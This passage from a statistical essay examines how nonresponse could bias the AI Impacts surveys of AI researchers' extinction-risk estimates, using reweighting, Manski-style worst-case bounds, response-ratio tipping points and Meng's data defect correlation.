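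The group figures are also noisy. The paper's chart of arrival dates by citation count covers 229 of the 1,714 people who answered that question. We would expect almost exactly 229 if the team had citation counts only for the 369 respondents it looked up. In that case the 59.0% comes from about 90 people, and the true difference between highly cited authors and the rest could be anywhere from about −10 to +13 points. Weighting on citations would then shift the result by between −1.1 and +1.4 points, which is still small. The 48.0% may come from even fewer people, because the median respondent had spent only five years in their area.

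### Workplace, gender and region

Industry authors have the largest shortfall. If they make up 28% of respondents, as the previous section assumed, they make up about 43% of the frame. Industry and academic respondents gave the same median answers, 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 5% for extinction. Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, with a median of 12.75% for "extremely good" compared with 10% in academia.

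Equal medians don't guarantee equal shares, however. Two groups can both have a median of 5% when 33% of one and 45% of the other give at least 10%. With a 15-point shortfall, each 10 points of difference between industry and academia would move the headline share by 1.5 points. The team could settle this by publishing the headline share for each group.

A limit on the effect of weighting by gender can be calculated without knowing how women answered. If women are 8% of respondents and 11.5% of the frame, and none of those who responded gave extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance, the share among everyone else would be 41%. Weighting women up by those 3.5 points would then lower the headline share by 1.4 points. The real effect must be much smaller, since the team reported only that women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

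Region is the only trait for which weighting clearly raises the estimated level of concern. Respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. They were 39% of the respondents whose region is known (624 of 1,609), but they responded at 84% of the average rate, which implies that they were about 46% of the frame. Across the three extinction questions together, the overall share giving 10% or more was about 47%. The Asian group's median implies that at least half of them gave 10% or more, so weighting on region adds at least 0.4 percentage points to the overall share. If 60% of them did, it adds 1.6 points.

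The paper gives the 84% for "people in Asia", but AI Impacts applies it in its FAQ to people who did their undergraduate study there. These groups differ because many researchers with Asian first degrees work in North America or Europe. The correction might also barely affect the headline 38%, because the median answer to the outcomes question that produced it was 5% in every region.

AI Impacts infers from the regional gap that an unbiased survey would find AI "more risky". That follows for region alone, but correcting for women and long-serving researchers would push the other way. A pessimistic total for the headline share subtracts 1.5 points for long-serving researchers (assuming a similar shift at the 10% threshold), 1.5 for a ten-point difference in industry and 1.4 for women, and adds nothing back for region. The total of 4.4 points would lower the share from 38% to between 33% and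 34%. Adding the shifts ignores overlaps between groups, which raking would take into account, but the inputs are already much more pessimistic than the evidence suggests. Changing the question's wording moves the share by more than this total, up to 13 points.

AI Impacts could add publication venue to its weights with almost no extra work, because it built the frame from venues and so knows the venue for everyone in it. Of the people who opened the 2023 survey, 58% had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and the team found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample. However, the team's comparison table covers only the dates of AI milestones, and the team published no response rates by venue.

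### Published reanalyses

The team has posted anonymised data from 2023 on the Open Science Framework. The main published reanalysis, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), examines how to turn individual forecasts of AI's arrival into one curve. He lists four main changes from earlier analyses: showing the spread of answers, combining the questions about tasks and occupations, using medians instead of means, and fitting more flexible curves. Nonresponse weights aren't among them. His code is open-source, and anyone can use it for their own analyses, according to AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so an analyst with data on nonrespondents' traits could add nonresponse weights to it fairly easily.

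Portfolio's article on the December 2024 wave mentions no weights, but a short news report could easily leave out a detail like this.

### What a small shift rules out

If weighting on a trait barely changes a figure, differences between respondents and the frame on that trait aren't distorting the figure much. So the 38% isn't high merely because too few industry researchers or senior people answered, unless those groups hold views very unlike the published ones.

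Weighting does not help when opinion affects who responds within a group. If 28% of both industry authors and academics in the frame are concerned, and concerned people in each group are one and a half times as likely to respond as the rest, about 37% of the respondents in each group will be concerned. Weighting on workplace leaves the estimate at 37%, nine points too high, because the share is the same in both groups.

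Grace's team argues that similar answers across workplaces, regions and question wordings are "robust evidence" that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk. Similar answers across workplaces and regions do show that changing the mix of these groups wouldn't overturn the result. But the answers would be just as similar in the invented frame above, where the survey is badly wrong.

### How strong an omitted trait would have to be

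Selection within groups amounts to a missing trait: something that the analyst didn't measure, such as interest in the long-run future of AI, predicts both responding and opinion. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, derived a formula for the bias that such an omission causes. They compare the weights the analyst actually used, *w*, with the ideal weights the analyst would have built if the omitted trait had been available. The error is the difference between the two. If both sets of weights average 1, then:

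bias = *ρ* × √( var(*Y*) × var(*w*) × *R*² ÷ (1 − *R*²) )

Here var(*Y*) is the variance of the answers and var(*w*) is the variance of the weights, both of which the analyst can calculate from the respondents. The other two quantities are unknown:

- *R*² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the ideal weights. It is 0 if the omitted trait has no effect on the weights and close to 1 if it accounts for nearly all their variation.
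- *ρ* is the correlation between the error and the answers. It is positive if concerned respondents are getting too much weight.

For the 2023 headline share, *Y* is 1 for a respondent who gave at least 10% and 0 for anyone else, so its variance is 0.378 × 0.622, or 0.235. The variance of the weights is Kish's design effect minus 1. The four-trait estimate in the previous section, about 1.2, is 1.23 with one more decimal place, so the variance is 0.23. The formula then becomes:

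bias ≈ *ρ* × 23 points × √( *R*² ÷ (1 − *R*²) )

These calculated combinations would each make the headline share ten points too high:

| *R*² of the omitted trait | Correlation *ρ* needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.14 |

A weak correlation is therefore enough if the ideal weights vary much more than the ones in use. This could happen in a survey that 85% of people ignore, for reasons the researchers mostly don't know.

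It's hard to judge whether an *R*² of 0.5 is large, so Hartman and Huang suggest benchmarking the omitted trait against the measured ones. Working in industry was the measured trait that most influenced response in 2023. An omitted trait that was equally common, affected response equally strongly and was unrelated to the four measured traits would have an *R*² of about 0.38. It would need a correlation of 0.55 with the answers to produce a ten-point bias.

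The shift rule shows that this is impossible. Suppose 28% of respondents belong to the hard-to-reach group and none of them are concerned. The share among everyone else would then be 52.5%, and the corrected figure would be about 30%, eight points below the published one. If the group instead differed from everyone else by ten points, as researchers with 20 or more years in the field do at the 5% threshold, the bias would be about 1.6 points. An omitted trait that resembles the measured ones could not change the published share much.

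The weak point of this argument is its assumption that unmeasured traits resemble the measured ones. Gender, region, workplace and citations are only loosely connected to opinions about AI risk, and a trait more closely tied to those opinions could bias the results much more. Hartman and Huang give the example of political interest in election polling, which predicts both who takes part and how people answer. Pollsters have no population figures for it, so they rarely weight on it. When they weight on age, education and other traits, only the part of political interest that those traits don't explain causes bias. For AI researchers, the closest equivalent is how much they had already thought about AI's social impacts, which goes with much larger differences in opinion than any trait in the seniority table. The survey records this for respondents, but nobody knows it for nonrespondents.

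Election polls also give examples of good traits to weight on. Hartman and Huang reweighted a poll of 770 Michigan voters from October 2020 by age, gender, race or ethnicity, education, party identification and whether people were born-again Christians. The Democratic lead fell from 7.3 points to 4.6, and the actual margin was 2.8. In North Carolina, with 619 respondents, a Democratic lead of 0.7 points became a Republican lead of 0.4, and Republicans actually won by 1.4. Weighting removed about 60% of the error in Michigan and half in North Carolina, although sampling error in polls this small is larger than either correction.

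Party identification is close to the opinion that the poll set out to measure. Surveys of AI authors have nothing comparable in their frames, so their weights are less likely to catch a bias. Weights based on rich information can also fail. Hartman and Huang describe the national polls of 2020 as among the most biased in 40 years, even though many pollsters had begun weighting on education after their mistakes in 2016. Weighting usually reduces bias when the traits used are related to the answers, but Hartman and Huang warn that it can also increase bias.

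### Researchers at frontier companies

Employment at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms that train the most capable models, may be one of these more powerful traits, but it is hard to measure. The survey team says in Portfolio that the December 2024 wave probably reached too few of these researchers, whose companies now publish less at the six venues.

Some frontier-company researchers still publish, and weights can partly correct for their low response. But the four-trait weights put them in the same "industry" category as someone who builds recommendation systems for an online shop. If frontier staff are harder to reach than other industry authors, or think differently from them, industry weights mostly assign their missing share to the other industry researchers. Recording each author's employer by name would help if enough frontier staff had responded to represent the others.

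The team never invited researchers who published nothing at the six venues in the relevant year. Hartman and Huang's formula doesn't cover them, because it assumes that everyone in the population has some chance, however small, of ending up in the survey. Weights only change how much each respondent's answers count, and this group has no respondents. An analyst could let frontier researchers who publish stand in for those who don't, but that means guessing that the two groups would answer alike, when a company may have kept the second group from publishing precisely because of what they work on.

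The shift rule can still estimate how much including this group would change the headline share. The group's share of respondents is zero, so the first factor is its whole share of the population. Suppose unpublished frontier researchers make up 5% of the population the survey should represent. If 70% of them are concerned, including them raises the headline share by 1.6 points. If 10% are, it falls by 1.4 points. If they make up 20% of the population, the changes are +6.4 and −5.6 points. Their share depends on whom the figure should describe. It is zero for authors at the six venues, but they may be most of the population if the figure describes "the people building advanced AI", as headlines sometimes put it.

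Public statements from people at these companies suggest high concern. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, estimated the risk of extinction in the coming ten years at above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

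These three estimates have different time limits and conditions, so they can't be averaged. They also come from people who chose to speak publicly, and Hubinger's job is to work on the problem. Colleagues who think the risk is negligible have less reason to announce a number. Researchers who thought the danger was large may also have declined to join such companies, which would make the staff less concerned than the field as a whole. Estimating the missing share would require a separate list of frontier-company researchers, perhaps compiled from the credits in the companies' technical reports, and a sample of them willing to answer the same questions.

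## Worst-case bounds on the share who see a serious risk

Weighting assumes that answers are missing at random within each group. An analyst can drop that assumption and work out the lowest and highest values the share could take, whatever the missing people believe. Economists call this "partial identification", because the data narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. Statisticians and sociologists tried versions of this idea as early as the 1950s, but formal analysis began with a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

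### How the interval follows from the counts

The bounds start from the identity behind the bias formula, in which the population share equals *r* × respondents' share + (1 − *r*) × nonrespondents' share. Here *r* has to be the fraction of the frame who answered the question itself, so that people who left before reaching it count as missing too. In 2023 that was 2,704 of 18,459, or 14.6%. The survey supplies *r* and the respondents' share, which is 37.8% to one decimal place. It supplies nothing about the nonrespondents' share, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Putting in those two extremes gives Manski's bounds:

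lowest possible share = *r* × respondents' share

highest possible share = *r* × respondents' share + (1 − *r*)

The same calculation works with people instead of percentages. About 1,022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 15,755 people with working addresses gave no answer. If none of the 15,755 were concerned (would have given 10% or more), the share in the frame would be 1,022 out of 18,459, or 5.5%. If all of them were, it would be 16,777 out of 18,459, or 90.9%. Every value in between is possible too, for some number of concerned people among the 15,755. (All the intervals for the AI Impacts survey in this section are calculations from published counts.)

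The interval is 85.4 points wide, and its width is always 1 − *r*. The answers affect only its position. If all 2,704 respondents had been concerned, it would run from 14.6% to 100%, which is just as wide. Inviting ten times as many authors would not change the width if they replied at the same rate.

Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied the bounds to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. The conventional estimate of Donald Trump's support, leaving out undecided voters, was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Assuming no knowledge of the people who didn't respond, Dominitz and Manski estimated it at 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. The AI Impacts survey had a response rate ten times higher, but its interval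 is still very wide.

Getting a definite answer to a simple question by recruitment alone would take a very high response rate. If the share of respondents who were concerned had stayed at 37.8%, AI Impacts would have needed answers from just over 80% of the authors to establish that fewer than half of them were concerned, and from about 26% to establish that at least a tenth were.

### Which people belong in the denominator

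The bounds of 5.5% and 90.9% apply to authors with a working email address. Other denominators give slightly different intervals. For the December 2024 wave, the table uses the press figures of 1,489 answers to the three extinction questions, 51% of which gave a probability of 10% or more.

| Wave | People counted | Number | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All names collected | about 21,800 | 4.7% to 92.3% |
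| 2023 | Email address found | 20,066 | 5.1% to 91.6% |
| 2023 | Address working | 18,459 | 5.5% to 90.9% |
| 2024 | All addresses invited | 19,874 | 3.8% to 96.3% |
| 2024 | Eligible, if the 472 discarded replies were the only mistakes | 19,402 | 3.9% to 96.2% |
| 2024 | Eligible, if mistaken invitees replied at the usual rate | about 15,300 | 5.0% to 95.2% |

The 2023 and 2024 rows come from different questions, so they shouldn't be treated as a trend. Within each wave, the endpoints move by at most about 1.5 percentage points, far less than the width of the bounds.

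The choice of denominator changes whom the interval describes. An analyst who counts only authors with working addresses, but applies the interval to all authors at the six venues, implicitly assumes that the 3,300 or so authors without a working address are as concerned as the rest. That may well be true, since an address usually fails because someone changed jobs or finished a degree. But a worst-case interval should not rely on that assumption, so it has to count those authors as missing.

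By contrast, the 2024 interval is too wide, because the list includes people whom AI Impacts never meant to invite and counting them as missing widens it. The last row of the table removes them, assuming they replied as often as everyone else, but still includes any addresses that bounced. If 8% bounced, as in 2023, the eligible list shrinks to about 14,100 and the interval becomes 5.4% to 94.8%, so the 2024 result can fairly be described as about 5% to 95%.

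Bounds for a question that the software gave to only some respondents must account for those who never saw it. In 2023, 655 people answered the extinction question with a hundred-year limit, and 41% of them, about 269 people, gave a probability of 10% or more. The software chose at random who saw this question, so the 655 represent everyone who answered any of the three extinction questions. That is 2,637 people, or 14.3% of the frame, and the interval is 5.9% to 91.6%. The lower end has a sampling error of roughly half a point either way, because 655 people represent 2,637. Dividing 269 by the full frame of 18,459 would give a lower bound of 1.5%, but this wrongly treats respondents who never saw the question as if they had refused it.

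### What the survey establishes without any assumption about nonrespondents

The lower bound is small but useful because it counts actual respondents. In October 2023, about 1,000 authors at leading AI venues put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from HLMI at 10% or more, and that count can't fall, whatever the other 17,000 believe. About 1,560 authors, or 57.8% of respondents, put the chance at 5% or more.

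Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and that the survey disproves this. The lower bound fully supports her. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes a stronger claim, that concern is "not limited to a small number of experts, but widely held" among AI researchers. The count of concerned respondents is enough to show that concern is not limited to a small number of experts. Whether it is widely held depends on how many of the 85% who did not respond share it, and on what "widely" means. The lower bound of 5.5% would be enough if that share counted as widely held, but most readers would take the phrase to mean a good deal more.

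About 1,680 respondents gave less than 10%, so at least 9% of the frame did. It would therefore also be an exaggeration to say that practically all AI researchers see a serious risk.

Even the count depends on taking the answers at face value, including those from people who had hardly thought about the question and may have written a round number to get past a page they couldn't skip. Bounds for nonresponse don't account for that kind of error.

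### Narrowing the interval one assumption at a time

Few people believe that the nonrespondents are all concerned or all unconcerned. Readers can replace these extremes with their own assumptions and recalculate the interval. The table gives the interval for the 2023 headline share under several assumptions.

| What must be true | Interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5% to 90.9% | 85.4 |
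| Nonrespondents are no less concerned than respondents | 37.8% to 90.9% | 53.1 |
| Nonrespondents are no more concerned than respondents | 5.5% to 37.8% | 32.3 |
| The two groups differ by at most 20 points | 20.7% to 54.9% | 34.1 |
| The two groups differ by at most 10 points | 29.3% to 46.3% | 17.1 |
| Never opening the survey has nothing to do with opinion | 31.3% to 48.6% | 17.3 |
| Only people who started the survey and missed this question could differ | 36.8% to 39.5% | 2.7 |

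If nonrespondents are no more concerned than respondents, the true share is at most 37.8%. This assumption fits the usual criticism of the survey, that people worried about AI are keener to fill in a questionnaire about its future. It concerns only the direction of the bias, so the lower bound stays at 5.5%, and a critic who accepts it has no grounds yet for saying how far the true share is below the published one. The evidence on region points the other way for at least one large group, since people with Asian first degrees answered less often and gave higher probabilities on the extinction questions. Someone who thought this pattern was typical would take 37.8% as the lower bound instead.

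**A limited gap.** Dominitz and Manski also derive bounds for a pollster who is willing to say that the two groups differ by no more than some amount, which they call δ. Replacing the extremes of 0% and 100% with the respondents' share minus or plus δ gives:

respondents' share − δ × (1 − *r*) to respondents' share + δ × (1 − *r*)

With a δ of 10 points, the share could be as low as 29.3% or as high as 46.3%, so concerned researchers would be a sizable minority. With a δ of 20 points, the share could be anywhere from about one in five to a majority. For the 2024 extinction questions, where 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more and about 15,300 people were eligible, a δ of 10 points gives a range of 42% to 60%. Reports that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk therefore don't establish that a majority do, even for readers who trust the survey a good deal.

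The formula can also combine a limit on how much nonrespondents differ from respondents with an assumption about the direction of the difference. Dominitz and Manski do this for the *New York Times* poll by assuming that supporters of the trailing candidate, Joe Biden, were less likely to respond. If nonrespondents were between 0 and 10 points less favourable to Trump than respondents, the estimate for Trump falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, plus or minus about 5 points. For the AI survey, assuming that nonrespondents were between 0 and 10 points less concerned gives a range of 29.3% to 37.8%.

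One justification for a δ of 10 is that some groups of respondents differ by about that much. Respondents with at least 20 years in their field were ten points less likely than respondents overall to give 5% or more. A δ of 10 therefore assumes that nonrespondents differ from respondents by no more than the longest-serving researchers differ from respondents overall. That seems plausible if people ignore surveys because they are busy, but much less so if many ignored this one because of what they think of it.

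Most of the 15,755 missing answers come from the 15,189 people who never opened the survey. Analysts could assume that never opening it is unrelated to opinion, and assume nothing about the other missing answers. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) takes this approach in a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's HIV status was missing because they had moved away during the survey. The paper assumes that moving is unrelated to HIV status and leaves the other missing results unrestricted. This is weaker than assuming that all answers are missing at random, and it tightens the bounds more when it covers more of the missing data.

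If people who never opened the AI survey are as concerned as people who did, the share concerned in the sampling frame equals the share among the 3,270 who opened it. This assumption covers 96% of the missing answers. Of the 3,270, 1,022 were concerned, 1,682 were not, and 566 are unknown because 492 left without answering anything and 74 answered something but not this question. The share concerned is therefore between 31.3%, if none of the 566 were concerned, and 48.6%, if all of them were.

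The case for the assumption is that the vague invitation gave most people no reason to expect questions about extinction. But even small failures of the assumption widen the interval considerably. If one in ten of the people who never opened the survey, about 1,520, stayed away because they guessed its topic or because of some opinion about such surveys, their views are unknown as well. The interval then becomes 21.3% to 64.9%, about two and a half times as wide, even though the other nine in ten had reasons unconnected with their opinions.

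The narrowest interval assumes that only item nonresponse matters, so it counts as unknown only the 74 people who started the survey but didn't get as far as this question. Quoting it as the uncertainty from nonresponse requires assuming that all 15,681 unit nonrespondents, including the 492 who opened the survey and left, are, taken together, exactly as concerned as the people who took part.

### Why bounds within groups don't help

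Analysts can work out the worst-case bounds for each group separately, then average them using each group's share of the frame. This doesn't narrow the interval, even though it uses more information.

As an invented but realistic example, suppose 8,000 of the 18,459 authors work in industry and the rest in academia. Of those in industry, 757 answered, and 30% of those 757 were concerned. The other 1,947 answers came from academics, about 41% of whom were concerned.

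| Group | Authors | Answered | Concerned | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8,000 | 757 | 227 | 2.8% | 93.4% |
| Academia | 10,459 | 1,947 | 795 | 7.6% | 89.0% |
| All | 18,459 | 2,704 | 1,022 | 5.5% | 90.9% |

The last row, the average of the two groups in proportion to their size, is identical to the interval without groups. The lowest case counts every missing person as unconcerned and the highest counts every missing person as concerned, so sorting them into groups first doesn't change the total. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weighting and imputation (filling in missing answers with estimates) are "useless" for a pollster who knows nothing about the nonrespondents' preferences. Manski and Joel Horowitz had earlier shown that conventional weights can make the bias worse in that situation.

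Groups do help an analyst who is willing to make an assumption about the nonrespondents in each one. Suppose that nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points in both industry and academia. The interval is then centred on the weighted estimate, 36.1% in this example, and runs from 27.6% to 44.7%. It is as wide as the unweighted interval for a δ of 10 but sits about 1.7 points lower. It becomes narrower only if knowing where people work makes a smaller δ believable. If the difference is at most 5 points in each group, the interval is 31.9% to 40.4%.

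Setting δ to zero in every group assumes that answers are missing at random, and it shrinks the interval to the weighted estimate. An analyst who reports a weighted estimate without an interval is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that there is no gap within groups.

### Adding sampling error

The calculations so far ignore sampling error. This is almost correct for the 2023 outcomes question, because AI Impacts invited every author it could reach and the 1,022 is a full count of the concerned people who answered. Sampling error matters if the aim is to describe a wider population, with the 2022 authors as one year's example. It also matters for the 2022 wave, which covered a random half of the authors at two conferences, and for the questions that only some respondents received.

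If we treat the 18,459 researchers in 2023 as a random sample, both ends of the interval are estimates with their own standard errors, about 0.17 points at the lower end and 0.21 at the upper end. Moving each end outwards by 1.96 standard errors, as in an ordinary 95% confidence interval, gives 5.2% to 91.3%.

Guido Imbens and Manski pointed out in 2004 that this is more cautious than necessary. Readers usually want an interval that contains the true share 95% of the time, which is a weaker demand than containing every value between the two true bounds. When the bounds are far apart, the true share can't be close to both, so an error at only one end can cause a miss. Pushing each end outwards by 1.645 standard errors is then enough. When the bounds coincide, there is only one value to cover, and the multiplier has to go back to 1.96. Imbens and Manski join the two cases by choosing the multiplier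 *c* that solves

Φ(*c* + width ÷ *s*) − Φ(−*c*) = 0.95

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *s* is the larger of the two standard errors. With a width of zero the solution is 1.96, and as the width grows it falls quickly towards 1.645.

Adjusting for sampling error barely changes the worst-case interval, which becomes 5.3% to 91.2%. The adjustment matters more under stronger assumptions. If nonrespondents differ from respondents by at most 10 points, each end of the interval has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the interval widens from 29.3% to 46.3% to 27.7% to 47.9%. If they do not differ at all, only the usual margin of error of 1.8 points either way remains.

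Dominitz and Manski combine the two sources of error in a single number. They recommend reporting the midpoint of the interval along with a "total margin of error", the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. With no knowledge of the nonrespondents, this is

½ × √( *r*² ÷ *N* + (1 − *r*)² )

where *N* is the number of respondents. The first term is sampling error and the second is possible bias. For the 2023 headline share, the result is 48.2%, plus or minus 42.7 points. Sampling error alone would contribute about 0.14 points. (Unlike the usual margin of error, the total margin has no multiplier of 1.96.)

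The midpoint is a strange headline figure. It is ten points higher than the respondents' share, although no answer suggests that nonrespondents are more worried. Even if no respondent had been concerned, the midpoint would have been 43%. Dominitz and Manski choose it because it minimizes the largest possible error. Reporting 38% could be wrong by 53 points, if every nonrespondent were concerned, while reporting 48% can't be wrong by more than about 43. That makes sense as protection against the worst case, but readers would almost certainly take 48% as a best guess about what researchers think. For this survey, the two ends of the interval are more informative. If nonrespondents are assumed to differ from respondents by at most 10 points in either direction, the midpoint is the respondents' own 37.8%, with a total margin of 8.6 points, and the problem disappears.

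### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The standard objection is that an interval from 5% to 91% tells readers almost nothing new. The statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing data in 1953 but dropped them because they often gave very conservative results, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Partial identification remains niche in political science, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) suggests this may be because researchers expect the bounds to be uselessly wide.

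The bounds in that paper are narrow because much less information is missing there. The paper estimates opinion in small regions, where analysts know how many people have each trait but not how many have each combination of traits. In a survey that 85% of people did not answer, most of the information about opinions is missing.

Manski's reply to the objection is that the width is itself a finding, because it measures how much of a published figure rests on assumptions about people who didn't answer. The bounds are 85 points apart, and the 38% is one value between them. Any narrowing of that range comes from added assumptions, not from the data. Under what Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In Dominitz and Manski's view, pollsters know that nonresponse can distort their figures and mention it in words, but the margin of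 error they publish covers only chance. Journalists repeat that margin, and readers take the polls to be more accurate than they are.

Wide bounds can also be good enough for some purposes. *Bounding MrP* notes that one end alone may be enough for a policy question that depends on a worst-case scenario. For example, an official deciding whether concern among AI researchers is too rare to deserve attention needs only the lower end. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which compares poverty over time, similarly argues that wide bounds don't necessarily prevent useful comparisons. It also calls the assumption that nonresponse in voluntary surveys is random implausible, even though survey designers mostly use weights that rely on it.

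The objection still has some force. The bounds don't distinguish likely values from absurd ones. A share of 90% requires all 15,755 authors who didn't respond to be concerned, when most of those who did respond were not, yet the interval gives it the same standing as a share of 35%. Election polls suggest that this is too pessimistic. The Michigan poll that Hartman and Huang reweighted was only 4.5 points out on the Democratic lead before any adjustment. Polls with response rates of a few per cent regularly come within several points of the result, which wouldn't happen if the worst case were typical.

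However, pollsters can estimate their errors by comparing their figures with the votes. The survey of AI researchers has no comparable track record, because no vote will show what researchers as a whole think about the risk of extinction. Pollsters also have outside information to limit what nonrespondents might think. Dominitz and Manski suggest, for example, that between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents favour Trump, because about two-thirds of voters identify with a party and these split evenly between the parties. This cuts the total margin of error from 49.3 points to 19.7. But that range is itself based on a Pew Research Center survey with a cumulative response rate of 4%, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

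For AI authors, no similar figure is available, so the size of the gap between respondents and nonrespondents has to come from reasoning about why people ignore the survey. Two people who accept every number AI Impacts has published can therefore draw different conclusions from the same 2,704 answers. If one thinks the gap can't exceed 10 points, the share who see a serious risk could be anywhere from about 29% to 46%, while if the other thinks 30 points is possible, the range is about 12% to 63%.

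## What nonrespondents would have to believe to change the result

A limit of 10 or 30 points on the gap between respondents and nonrespondents is hard to judge, because nobody has seen the nonrespondents' answers. It may be easier to judge how much a person's opinion affects their chance of filling in a survey. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst can represent the strength of that effect with a single number, recalculate the share for a range of its values, and report the value at which a conclusion fails, called the tipping point.

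### The response ratio

The simplest such number is the response ratio, λ: how many times likelier concerned researchers are to answer than everyone else. Write *p* for the true share of concerned people in the frame, *a* for the fraction of them who answer, and *b* for the fraction of the others who answer. Concerned respondents then make up *p* × *a* of the frame, and other respondents make up (1 − *p*) × *b*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a respondent is concerned:

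*p*_R ÷ (1 − *p*_R) = λ × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where λ = *a* ÷ *b*

Here *p*_R is the respondents' share, 37.8% in 2023. Selection multiplies the odds by λ, so dividing by λ undoes it. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = *p*_R ÷ (*p*_R + λ(1 − *p*_R))

With a ratio of 2, the true share is 0.378 ÷ (0.378 + 2 × 0.622), or 23%. The formula is exact even if concerned researchers don't all behave alike, because *a* and *b* are averages over each group.

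The table applies it to the headline share. The last three columns also use the response rate for this question, 14.6%. (All the figures for the AI Impacts survey in this section are calculations from published counts.)

| Who is likelier to answer | λ | Share of the frame concerned | Share of nonrespondents concerned | Concerned people who answered | Others who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
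| Others, 3 times | 0.33 | 65% | 69% | 9% | 26% |
| Others, 2 times | 0.50 | 55% | 58% | 10% | 20% |
| Others, 1.5 times | 0.67 | 48% | 49% | 12% | 17% |
| Neither | 1 | 38% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Concerned, 1.5 times | 1.5 | 29% | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| Concerned, 2 times | 2 | 23% | 21% | 24% | 12% |
| Concerned, 3 times | 3 | 17% | 13% | 33% | 11% |

The response rate doesn't appear in the formula, so a ratio of 2 lowers 38% to 23% whether 10% or 40% of the people invited reply. The fall in the response rate between the 2023 and 2024 waves therefore didn't make the results more sensitive to any given ratio.

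A higher response rate limits how many times likelier concerned authors can be to respond than other authors. If every concerned author on the 2023 list had replied, this ratio would have been about 10.4, and the concerned share of the list would have been 5.5%, the worst-case minimum. If 60% of authors had answered, with the same 37.8% of respondents concerned, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.1.

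### Tipping points for the headline share

Running the formula backwards gives the ratio at which each conclusion stops being true.

| Conclusion about all authors on the list | Response ratio at which it fails | Nonrespondents' share at that point | Concerned people who answered | Others who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than a third are concerned | 1.2 | 33% | 17% | 14% |
| At least a quarter are | 1.8 | 23% | 22% | 12% |
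| At least a fifth are | 2.4 | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| At least a tenth are | 5.5 | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Fewer than half are | 0.61 | 52% | 11% | 18% |

The claim that at least a tenth of these authors are concerned is very hard to overturn. For it to be false, more than half of all concerned authors would have to have answered an emailed questionnaire that nine in ten of the others ignored. The claim that more than a third are concerned is fragile. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* correctly applies "over a third" to participants, but extending it to AI researchers assumes that concerned authors were less than about 1.2 times as likely to respond as the others.

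The claim "at least a fifth" falls between these two, failing at a ratio of 2.4. For comparison, academics responded at almost twice the rate of industry authors in the earlier calculation, although workplace is a different kind of trait from an opinion about catastrophe.

Two other sources of error lower the tipping points. One is chance. If the respondents' share is treated as a sample estimate and set at the bottom of its margin of error, 36.0%, "at least a fifth" fails at a ratio of 2.25 instead of 2.4. The other is the mix of groups. The most pessimistic total from single-trait weighting lowered the headline share by 4.4 points, to about 33.4%. If opinion also affects response within each group, a ratio of about 2.0 then takes the share below a fifth, and 4.5 takes it below a tenth. (Strictly, the analyst should apply the ratio inside each group and then average, but the difference is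 small when the groups have similar shares.)

The 51% reported from AI Impacts' December 2024 wave comes from the extinction questions, so its tipping points differ. A ratio of 1.04 is enough to turn that majority into a minority, but bringing the share below a fifth would take a ratio of 4.2.

### The same idea as a correlation

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng expressed the link between opinion and response as a correlation in 2018. Give each person in the frame a 1 if they answered and a 0 if they didn't, and another 1 or 0 for whether they are concerned. The correlation between the two columns is the *data defect correlation*, or ddc. Meng's identity, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) presents it, is:

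error of the survey's figure = ddc × √((1 − *f*) ÷ *f*) × σ

where *f* is the fraction of the frame who answered and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole frame. Like the bias formula in the first section, this holds for any survey without assumptions. The three factors measure the quality of the data, their quantity, and how varied opinion is.

In 2023, *f* was 14.6%, so the middle factor was 2.4. If the ddc were 0.05, which most people would call negligible, the survey's figure would be about 6 points too high and the true share would be about 32%. This would mean that 17% of concerned authors and 13% of the others responded, a ratio of 1.3.

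Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people, all of them answering, who would give an estimate with the same typical error:

effective sample size ≈ (*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) ÷ ddc²

With a data defect correlation (ddc) of 0.05, the 2,704 answers contain about as much information on this question as 69 answers from a random sample. Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 2,200, but it doesn't account for opinions affecting who responds.

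Combining Meng's formulas with the response ratio simplifies the result:

effective sample size ≈ λ ÷ ((λ − 1)² × *p*_R × (1 − *p*_R))

| Response ratio | ddc | Error in the headline share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
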